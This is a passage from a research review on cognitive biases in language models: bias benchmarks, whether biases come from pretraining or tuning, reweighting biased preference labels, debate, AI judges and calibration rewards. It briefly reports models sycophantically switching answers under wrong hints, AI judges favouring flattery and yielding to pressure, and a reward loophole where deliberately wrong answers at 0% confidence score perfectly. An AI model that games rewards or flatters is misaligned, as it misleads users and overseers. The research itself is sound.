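In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) tested 20 finished models on 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. All the prompts describe decisions by managers. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, a manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promotion. The bias-inducing prompt begins with a question about whether the manager will spend more than, say, 87%.

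The anchoring score is the change in the model's answer divided by the larger of its two answers. If the model answers 40% without the anchor and 60% with it, the score is (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33. The same 20-point change from 10% to 30% would score 0.67, twice as high.

The average score was 0.41 for the framing effect and 0.39 for anchoring, even though the models could reason freely before choosing. Two other biases were strongly reversed from the human pattern. For example, people tend to favour the status quo, but these models tended to choose change, with an average score of −0.42.

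More capable models were not clearly less biased. GPT-4o scored 0.48 for framing, higher than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.40. The smallest Llama model had the lowest framing score, 0.10, but it failed to choose any option in a third of all the tests. As with the base DaVinci, a weak model can look unbiased because it responds to little in the prompt.

Malberg and colleagues also averaged the size of the scores, ignoring their direction. The language models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, while a program that chose at random scored 0.54. This measure counts inconsistency as bias, so a fall in it after tuning could mean only that the model had become more consistent.

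The 30 biases do not include base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy or miscalibrated confidence. The closest is conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little after seeing new evidence, which is roughly the opposite of base-rate neglect. The average conservatism score was 0.03, but scores for individual models ranged from −0.44 to 0.60.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined some of these tests with three other collections and ran them on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They sorted biases into four families and defined one of them as arising from training such as RLHF. The main example in that family is choosing whichever option comes first. The models did this 77–79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance.

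That definition includes a cause that Huang and colleagues could not test. They studied only finished models, so they could not check whether the habit was there before RLHF. Prompts that warned against the bias greatly reduced the models' reliance on an option's position but made errors of judgement, such as anchoring, slightly worse. Huang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that training for chat produced the position bias and that the errors of judgement have a deeper source. But biases from either pretraining or preference tuning might be easy or hard to correct.

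More recent tests of finished models also show that the task matters. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compared 1,521 replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models did better than people on a task that required applying a rule, but made human-like errors on tasks about the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). The pattern varied between languages and models. The researchers tested no earlier versions of these models, so the errors could have come from any stage of training.

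### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a better experiment to revisit where biases come from. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, each originally used to tune one of the models. They tuned both models on both sets, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12 models. If the example answers create the biases, models tuned on the same set should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining creates them, the similarity should be between models with the same base.

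They measured 32 biases in each model, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues. These are the scores for two of the biases:

| Base model | Example answers | Framing effect, three runs | Mean | Belief bias on valid arguments, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | −0.23 |
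| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.10 |

Swapping the example answers hardly changed the means, but the two base models differed greatly. Status-quo bias was less stable. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, although they differed only in random seed. Someone comparing a single model before and after tuning could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the training.

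To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the points. For one model, the silhouette is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by example answers and 0.014 for grouping at random.

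Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of example answers, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the score does not isolate the effect of the text. The researchers found the same pattern in six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in size.

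The tuning in the main experiment was also fairly light. To save money, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan-T5, which was fully tuned, scored 0.44 for framing and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, far above the 0.11 and 0.10 of the lightly tuned copies. More thorough tuning may therefore preserve less of the base model's pattern. The Llama 2 and Mistral results ease this concern somewhat, since those models had been fully tuned by their makers.

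Tuning did not always move scores in the human direction. In the original tuned version of OLMo, the certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, and the belief score for valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The belief score for invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53. Both belief scores would change this way if the model had simply become more likely to answer "invalid" when an argument concerned real things, so the changes may have little to do with believability.

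These results are consistent with the earlier finding that tuned models are more biased, because tuning can make biases visible while the base model largely determines which ones appear. But the experiment tested only instruction tuning. None of the 12 models learned from preference labels, so it gives no estimate of how much those labels can change a model's biases. Still, Itzhak and colleagues show that pretraining is a serious alternative explanation whenever a finished model is biased.

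### Whether a base model can fail a reasoning test

All comparisons with base models assume that a base model's reply is an attempt to answer the question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that this assumption is unjustified. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and plausible text can contain wrong answers. For example, a textbook may print a question and a wrong answer, then explain the mistake. A base model that follows this pattern might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong, but the usual scoring method counts only the "C".

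Chan and colleagues found examples of biased answers in the text used to pretrain OLMo 2, including a passage showing how a student might get a Bayesian inference problem wrong. Good teaching material can therefore train a base model to write biased answers, and filtering out low-quality pages would not remove this material.

They also tested 13 base models on arguments about invented people. In one example, the first premise is that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. If the second premise is that Ann had lunch, it follows that Sam made dinner, but if the second premise is that Sam made dinner, it does not follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both arguments by naming the person who had appeared only once and repeating what the first premise said about them. This gives a valid conclusion in the first case and a fallacy in the second.

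Chan and colleagues conclude that neither reply shows whether the model can reason. They tested no tuned models, so their experiment does not show that tuning removes the habit. They acknowledge that base and tuned models are not sharply distinct, because developers often mix example answers into pretraining data, and that base models' test results still help predict how well their tuned versions will do.

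The argument is a convincing warning against saying that a base model believes a fallacy, but it matters less for how preference labels affect behaviour. Preference tuning strengthens or weakens answers a model already produces, so it can act on a tendency to complete arguments fallaciously whether or not that tendency counts as reasoning. Before-and-after studies are at greater risk of the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a base model with a score of zero has no bias to pass on to the tuned model.

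Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how much the prompt format can distort such a comparison. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then added a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a user saying they think the answer is B. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong option.

When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in plain text, which both base and tuned models can read, tuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six models and raised it in one, OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%. The OLMo 2 increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' written replies. In a chat format, with markers to show who was speaking, tuning appeared to increase switching in four models, but in three of them the increase vanished or reversed in plain text. Four of the six base models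 could barely answer questions in the chat format, so they had few right answers to abandon.

Wrong hints are closer to sycophancy than to the classic biases, so these figures can't be used to correct the scores of Itzhak and colleagues, though those scores have a similar weakness. Itzhak and colleagues judged base models by the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, and tuned models by what they wrote. A small check with the tuned models suggested that the scoring method made little difference, but it could not show whether the base models had understood the task.

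### Models with a saved version from every stage

The cleanest comparisons use models whose developers released a version from each stage of training, notably the Tulu and OLMo families from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can then compare two tuned models that both answer questions, one from just before preference tuning and one from just after. Laubrock had such versions for some models, but Cheung and colleagues had none for Llama 3.1.

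Gupta and colleagues used these versions to follow the effect of wrong hints. They first showed that the effect can emerge with little or no tuning, and without any rater rewarding the model for agreeing with someone. After tuning on about 200 ordinary example answers, none containing a hint, the Llama 3.1 base model switched answers in chat format at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Even without training, the base model gave in on 69% of test items when eight ordinary exchanges were placed before the question, up from 22% without them.

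They then compared models just after DPO with the same models after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Hints had a stronger effect after that stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The final stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, so preference labels were not the direct cause. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished one might well have attributed the increase to RLHF.

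The increase depends on the training recipe. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was less responsive to hints than the Tulu model made from the same base. Reasoning before answering cut the Tulu model's switching from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. This fits the puzzle results, where reasoning helps most when the question contains everything needed to answer it.

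Two other studies include the step most relevant here, from instruction tuning to DPO. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), DPO made almost no difference to social stereotyping in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The model's overall score on a stereotype test was 0.591 before DPO, 0.599 after it, and 0.594 after the later reinforcement learning.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), which tracks a model's tendency to favour the harmless one of several options, found a much larger change in OLMo 3.1 32B. In the version tuned for conversation, this tendency stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped at DPO. In a related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, it stayed close to the base model's level through the same sequence of stages.

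The conversational model's preference pairs ranked replies to chat prompts, while the Think model's pairs compared a strong reasoning model's output with a weak one's on reasoning tasks. The models may have differed in other ways too, but the conversational model most likely learned to favour harmless options from its pairs during DPO. This shows that a tendency absent after instruction tuning can appear during preference tuning. It is not evidence that models learn reasoning errors from DPO, because developers usually want models to favour harmless options.

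The same design would work for the classic biases. Because the OLMo versions are public, researchers could run the certainty, framing and belief prompts on the versions from just before and just after DPO without training a model. A rise in the scores would suggest that the preference stage increased the bias, and a comparison with the Think model would help show whether the content of the pairs was responsible. Researchers would still need to check who or what ranked the answers to find out whether the bias came from human raters.

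## Correcting or down-weighting biased labels

Developers who think that some preference labels reward bad reasoning can give those labels less weight, collect labels differently, or have an AI judge compare the responses. Each remedy requires a way to tell a mistaken label from one that reflects an unusual but genuine preference, and the labels alone do not provide it.

### Why choices alone do not reveal a bias

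Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which captures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even a complete record of someone's actions is compatible with their wanting anything.

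A label that favours answer B, which gives 90%, over answer A, which gives 9%, could come from a rater who neglects base rates, one who knows the right figure but prefers B's advice, or even one who wants patients to get wrong figures and is very good at finding them. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity. If 70% of raters choose B, a β of 1 with B scoring 0.85 above A fits the labels perfectly. A β of −1 with A scoring 0.85 above B fits them equally well, although nobody sets β to −1.

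Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, one of the simplest accounts of any behaviour is that the person wants to do exactly what they did and has no biases. Reversing both what the person wants and the way they act on it also turns a sensible account into an opposite one that is about equally simple and still fits the behaviour. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. Their proof concerns someone acting step by step in a known environment, but the argument applies just as well to labels.

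Correcting or down-weighting labels that reward arithmetic errors requires only the modest assumption that people who ask about a test result want the right figure. When the standard is contested, as it is for omission bias, the correction has to assume that the standard is right, which is the point in dispute.

Some methods assume instead that the consensus is right. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the true preference behind each label as unknown and estimates it together with each rater's reliability. In a simple version, with five raters who are each right 70% of the time, three votes to two for B would give a 70% probability that B is better. Raters who kept choosing A would look unreliable and lose influence. This helps against careless raters but increases the bias when most raters share an error. Filtering out inconsistent raters has a similar weakness, since a person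 can neglect base rates consistently.

### Weighting labels by the chance of bias

Horter and colleagues get the outside assumption from an AI judge. For each label, the judge estimates D, the chance that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets its own value of β, which acts as a weight:

weight = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. Suppose the judge puts D at 0.6 for a label that favours answer B and at 0.2 for one that favours answer A:

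- Label for B: logistic(30 × (0.40 − 0.60)) = logistic(−6) ≈ 0.0025
- Label for A: logistic(30 × (0.40 − 0.20)) = logistic(6) ≈ 0.9975

If three raters chose B and one chose A, ordinary fitting with every weight at 1 would put B ahead by ln 3, or 1.10. With the new weights, the best fit puts A ahead by about 5.6, because the one sound label affects the fit about 400 times as strongly as each biased one when the rewards start out equal. The method still needs some sound labels. If all four raters had chosen B, the labels would still favour B, but very weakly.

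Horter and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a base model, using the simulated labels described earlier. Their larger collection of questions covers 29 biases, and the model had to answer each question by writing A or B. The untuned model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. These are the results after tuning:

| Biased labels for each sound one | Sound answers, fixed weights | Sound answers, weights from the AI judge |
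|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels to each sound one, ordinary tuning left the model giving almost no sound answers. Setting every weight to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made little difference, because a fixed weight only rescales the rewards. Random weights also failed, because they down-weight sound labels as often as biased ones. The judge's weights left the model better than it had been before tuning, even though most of its training labels were biased. They also improved a second base model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. The tuned Mistral model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, fell by half a point, which could be chance.

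The judge has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. On the smaller collection, weights based only on whether the question invited bias gave 9.4% sound answers, about the same as the 9.9% from fixed weights, while weights based on the chosen answer gave 54.6%. Giving every label on a tricky question a low weight also reduces the weight of labels from raters who got it right. The smaller collection had only 21 test questions, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

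The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Across the 29 types, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement over fixed weights was 0.84. The share of sound answers rose by over 80 points on the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore combines near-complete success on most biases with almost no success on a few.

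The judge, a small Mistral model, tended to label the sound answer as the biased one for some biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the judge's verdicts. Someone therefore still had to decide in advance which answers were biased, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires.

The test used simulated labels, and it was also easier for the judge than real preference data would be. Every pair contained one biased answer and one sound one, and the judge only had to identify which was which. Most pairs in ordinary preference data lack this contrast. If the judge found no difference in bias between two answers, it would set D to 0.5 whichever one the rater had chosen, and with these settings the label's weight would be 0.05. The method would then discard most of what a model could learn from ordinary labels about tone, clarity and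 usefulness. A developer would need a judge that can mark both answers as unbiased, or at least a different threshold.

### Modelling what raters know and believe

A developer can also account for the rater's reliability, instead of starting from the answer as Horter and colleagues do. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their real values, given what they know and can judge. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models rewarded factual accuracy more than models trained with existing methods.

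According to Horter and colleagues, this approach estimates a label's reliability from signs such as the time the rater spent or the predicted difficulty of the question. A similar method, which weighted labels by the question alone, failed in their test, but their collections contained only questions designed to provoke a bias, so there were no easy ones to learn from. In a mixed dataset, a reward model could learn that raters value accuracy from the labels on easy questions, then apply that to the hard questions, whose labels count for less. This would work for base-rate neglect only if the model could already tell that 9% is the accurate answer.

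Developers can also reinterpret a label instead of discounting it. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs to interpret their feedback. Suppose a developer knows that a rater takes a 90% accurate test to mean a 90% chance of disease. The rater's choice of B is then evidence that they want accurate answers, and so a reason to reward A. But this requires knowing the rater's belief, which the choice alone doesn't reveal. If the rater chose B for its kindness, the same reinterpretation would get their wishes wrong.

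### Changing the rating task

Preventing biased labels may work better than repairing them. The two methods that worked best for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were training raters and showing them numbers. For the medical answers, that would mean teaching raters to count people or showing them the table of 1,000 people beside the two replies.

It is less clear whether such training carries over to new material. In another experiment, with ten people per group, participants learned a criterion in the delivery game and then judged moves in a spaceship game. A simple criterion, the points a path had earned so far, carried over, but a harder one, how far a path fell short of the best possible decisions, did not. Participants who had learned the harder criterion also had more trouble staying focused. Bayes' rule is probably closer to the harder criterion, though counting makes the rule easier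 to apply.

Labels that follow the intended criterion can still be poor training data. After people learned to judge by points earned, their labels fitted that criterion closely, but the rewards researchers inferred from them produced comparatively poor play. The study did not try to correct irrational judgements, so it applies to probability errors only by analogy. Instruction may also have little effect, since Stanovich and West's participants mostly kept their answers after reading the Bayesian explanation.

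D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting labels is partly survey research and that developers should hold it to the same standards. They find that current practice falls short on, among other things, construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. "Which answer is better?" has poor construct validity because it mixes accuracy with tone and advice. If developers asked separately whether the figure is right and which reply would be more useful to the patient, they could reward B's manner without rewarding its mistake.

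D'Alonzo and colleagues pay particular attention to how developers select and instruct raters. The instructions tell raters what counts as a good answer, so the labels reflect more than the raters' own tastes. A developer could therefore make a small addition to the instructions, asking raters to check any probability before comparing the prose. This would do little for raters who check the figure and still wrongly get 90%.

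### Experts, more time and written critiques

Hiring subject experts may not fix biased labels, because they can still make mistakes about probability, as the gynaecologists who answered 80–90% did. Experts may also respond to the same superficial features as everyone else. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared choices between pairs of outputs with scores against a rubric (a list of criteria), and the difference between the two methods persisted across annotators with different levels of experience. About 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length. This may not reflect a bias, because the way the researchers constructed the better outputs also made them longer.

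More time helps raters when it lets them get information they lack. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) cites an earlier result on hard questions about long stories. Readers with 45 seconds got fewer than half right, while those with no time limit got 89%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of extra time, because the set contained only questions that the fast readers had struggled with. The extra time also let people read the story, whereas a rater who neglects a base rate has usually read that figure already and thought it irrelevant.

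Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that time for research can strengthen a mistaken belief. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and could then check it online. After their research they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half also received questions written by GPT-4 to help them test its claims, but these gave no overall advantage.

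Recchia and colleagues also re-examined transcripts from earlier research in which people helped by a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On factual questions, much of the benefit could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. People can score well this way without being able to catch the model's mistakes, an ability raters need when answer B is wrong.

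A written critique goes further than a checklist because it tells the rater what is wrong, but its value depends on the critic being right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 with an AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. People who were wrong ended up with the right answer 74.7% of the time when the adviser correctly contradicted them, but people who were right kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

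At those rates, contradicting people does more good than harm if the adviser is right in more than about 40% of the disagreements (0.747q = 0.507(1 − q), where q is the share in which the adviser is right). A model that reliably solves Bayesian problems would easily exceed that threshold, so showing raters a note that B ignores the 1% base rate might well correct many labels. But people in this experiment were judging facts, and an intuition about probability may be harder to correct. An adviser that shares the raters' error would also reinforce it.

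### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Michael and colleagues compared debates with consultations, in which judges heard from a single adviser, using questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. When people argued, judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultations. When AI models argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate gave no advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, later found that human judges were more accurate and better calibrated with AI debates than with a single AI adviser. Letting the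 judges join in did not improve their accuracy.

Two later experiments are more relevant to the problem of biased raters because they recorded what people believed beforehand. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements about little-known technologies. About half the judges started with a false general belief.

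| Correct judgements | One adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, 48.8% | 41.3%, 57.6% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, but consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, did not. Many judges were still wrong after debate. Their accuracy in the second experiment was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. In the first experiment, judges' confidence became more accurate but remained too high. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25.

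Accuracy rose further, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined the weighted votes of several human judges after a debate. But when similar AI judges discussed their answers, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

These studies tested factual questions, and debate may work differently on errors of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman's tests of paired arguments were in effect debates with one turn each, and the invalid argument won in the Linda problem but lost in the die game. A longer debate could help with the medical question, because A's defender could ask how many healthy people test positive, and B's defender would have no good reply. Recchia and colleagues tried one-turn debates with people who were already consulting GPT-3.5. Those who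 saw a debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone.

Khan and colleagues report that confident verdicts after a debate were especially reliable. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and gave 94% accuracy. A developer could similarly discard hesitant labels. This might backfire for base-rate neglect, since many people find a biased answer of 90% obvious and the correct answer of 9% doubtful.

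### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge can work through Bayes' rule for every pair, at little cost and without getting tired. On Horter and colleagues' smaller collection, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs, and its accuracy was over 93% on each of the eight biases, including base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. For textbook errors like these, a strong model is probably a better judge than most human raters.

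If the judge can identify the biased answer, it could label the pair itself. Horter and colleagues did not compare their weighting method with this alternative, which might have done as well on their data. Human labels may still be worth keeping because the answers in real pairs differ in much besides bias, and people may be better than a model at judging which explanation a frightened patient would find clear. A developer could use the judge only for pairs in which one answer contains a demonstrable error, and leave the rest to human raters.

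AI judges have their own biases. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose flattering answers far more often than people did, and in Wu's experiment most of them changed their verdicts under pressure. Debate doesn't reliably correct their errors. In tests by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

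Replacing a thousand raters with one AI judge also removes the variety that lets some people notice what others miss. If the judge is biased against hedges, it will mark them down in every pair. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text and labels may not. Rahman and colleagues found that instructions can change a judge's accuracy considerably. After debates, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona and 70.1% for people.

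If no judge is reliable, a developer might rely less on preference tuning. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small models and people with limited time. They found that comparisons were more useful for improving the example answers used in instruction tuning than for preference tuning. The comparisons still decide which examples to replace, so raters who share a bias could replace a sound example with a biased one.

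### The charge of paternalism

Discounting people's choices because they chose badly sounds paternalistic, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of letting a model decide what someone really prefers. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. They add that a model should not adopt people's effort-saving shortcuts without scrutiny, since many users will accept its advice without much question.

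The first part of the reply has two weaknesses. First, experiments show how groups tend to err, not why a particular rater chose answer B. If a rater knew the right figure and chose B for its advice, they made no mistake about probability, but the weighting would still almost erase their label because D depends on the answer and not on the rater's reasons. Second, even a long record of experiments doesn't establish that a choice is an error. Repeated findings that people favour inaction, for example, don't show that they are wrong to do so.

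The second part is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing what the rater wanted. A patient who asks for a probability should not get one that is wrong by a factor of ten, and a developer can act on that without claiming to have recovered anyone's true preference.

The deference a label deserves also depends on its purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, those whose labels are evidence about some matter, and those who have authority over how the model should behave. Discounting mistaken labels on the medical question is not paternalistic if the labels are evidence about which answer is correct, and the developer may also overrule raters who only extend its own judgement.

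Down-weighting labels is open to a serious objection when the raters have authority, as they might if a company asked a cross-section of the public how a chatbot should answer moral dilemmas. If the company then discounted every vote for inaction as omission bias, it would overrule the people it had asked. Leaving such votes alone isn't neutral either. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers have already chosen the raters, told them what to value and combined their conflicting judgments. But a company that discounts votes on contested questions should at least publish which ones it discounts and why, so that the people affected can object.

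## Rewarding calibrated and correct reasoning directly

Horter and colleagues weight labels by their estimated bias, but the reward still comes from raters' choices. When a question has a known answer, a developer can instead have a program check the model's reply. On the medical question, a reply of about 9% would get a reward of 1 and a reply of 90% would get 0, no matter how many people preferred the 90%. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the standard way to train models that reason step by step.

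Checking only the final answer does nothing to discourage overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, it scores 0.70 on average whether it states 70% confidence or 100%. Admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing never scores lower.

### Why a squared-error reward favours honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a stated confidence against what turned out to be true. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and outcome, is proper. Subtracting it from 1 turns it into a reward:

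reward = 1 − (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. The rewards for an answer that is right 70% of the time are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
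|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Squaring the gap between stated confidence and the outcome keeps the model from learning to exaggerate. If the reward were 1 minus the plain gap, a model that is right 70% of the time would earn 0.58 on average by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%.

The Brier reward has a loophole when a developer uses it alone. A model that deliberately answers nonsense and states 0% confidence earns a perfect 1 every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer:

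reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model states its true probability of being right, p, its reward averages p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. In the 70% example, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

Some proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, so its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If a developer added it to the correctness reward, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get 0. The model would gain by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues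 prove that bounded proper rules, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

A proper scoring rule could also teach a model to use base rates. Suppose a model estimates the chance of disease for many people who have tested positive, and a hospital later records that about 9% of them were ill. The Brier reward averages 0.92 for a model that gives 9% and 0.26 for one that gives 90%. This reward doesn't require a rater who likes the 9% answer or knows Bayes' rule. But what the model learns depends on whose outcomes the hospital records. If most of the people it tested already had symptoms, the model would learn the higher figure that is right for them.

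### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

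| Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the error, to 0.21, which is still large. The model also gave conflicting answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

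In the middle row, calibration on unfamiliar questions got worse even though no rater took part in the training. So a model that becomes overconfident during reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned this from the preference labels of people who dislike hedges.

The model trained with the new reward was also asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this explains only a little of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis cut its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of only 0.09 without any analysis.

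Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was about 73% with either reward, and the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks. A variant first trained to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was seven points lower.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score and avoid its loophole in another way. Their model writes an answer and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewards only the confidence rating, so the model cannot gain by answering badly. They cap the penalty because a mistake made with full confidence would otherwise receive an infinite one. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia and tested it on two other sets of questions.

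| Questions | Calibration error, before and after | Right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training task) | 0.346, 0.023 | 59%, 86% | 63.1%, 63.1% |
| Medical exams | 0.448, 0.115 | 51%, 66% | 50.7%, 51.6% |
| Common sense | 0.282, 0.293 | 54%, 64% | 68.6%, 71.6% |

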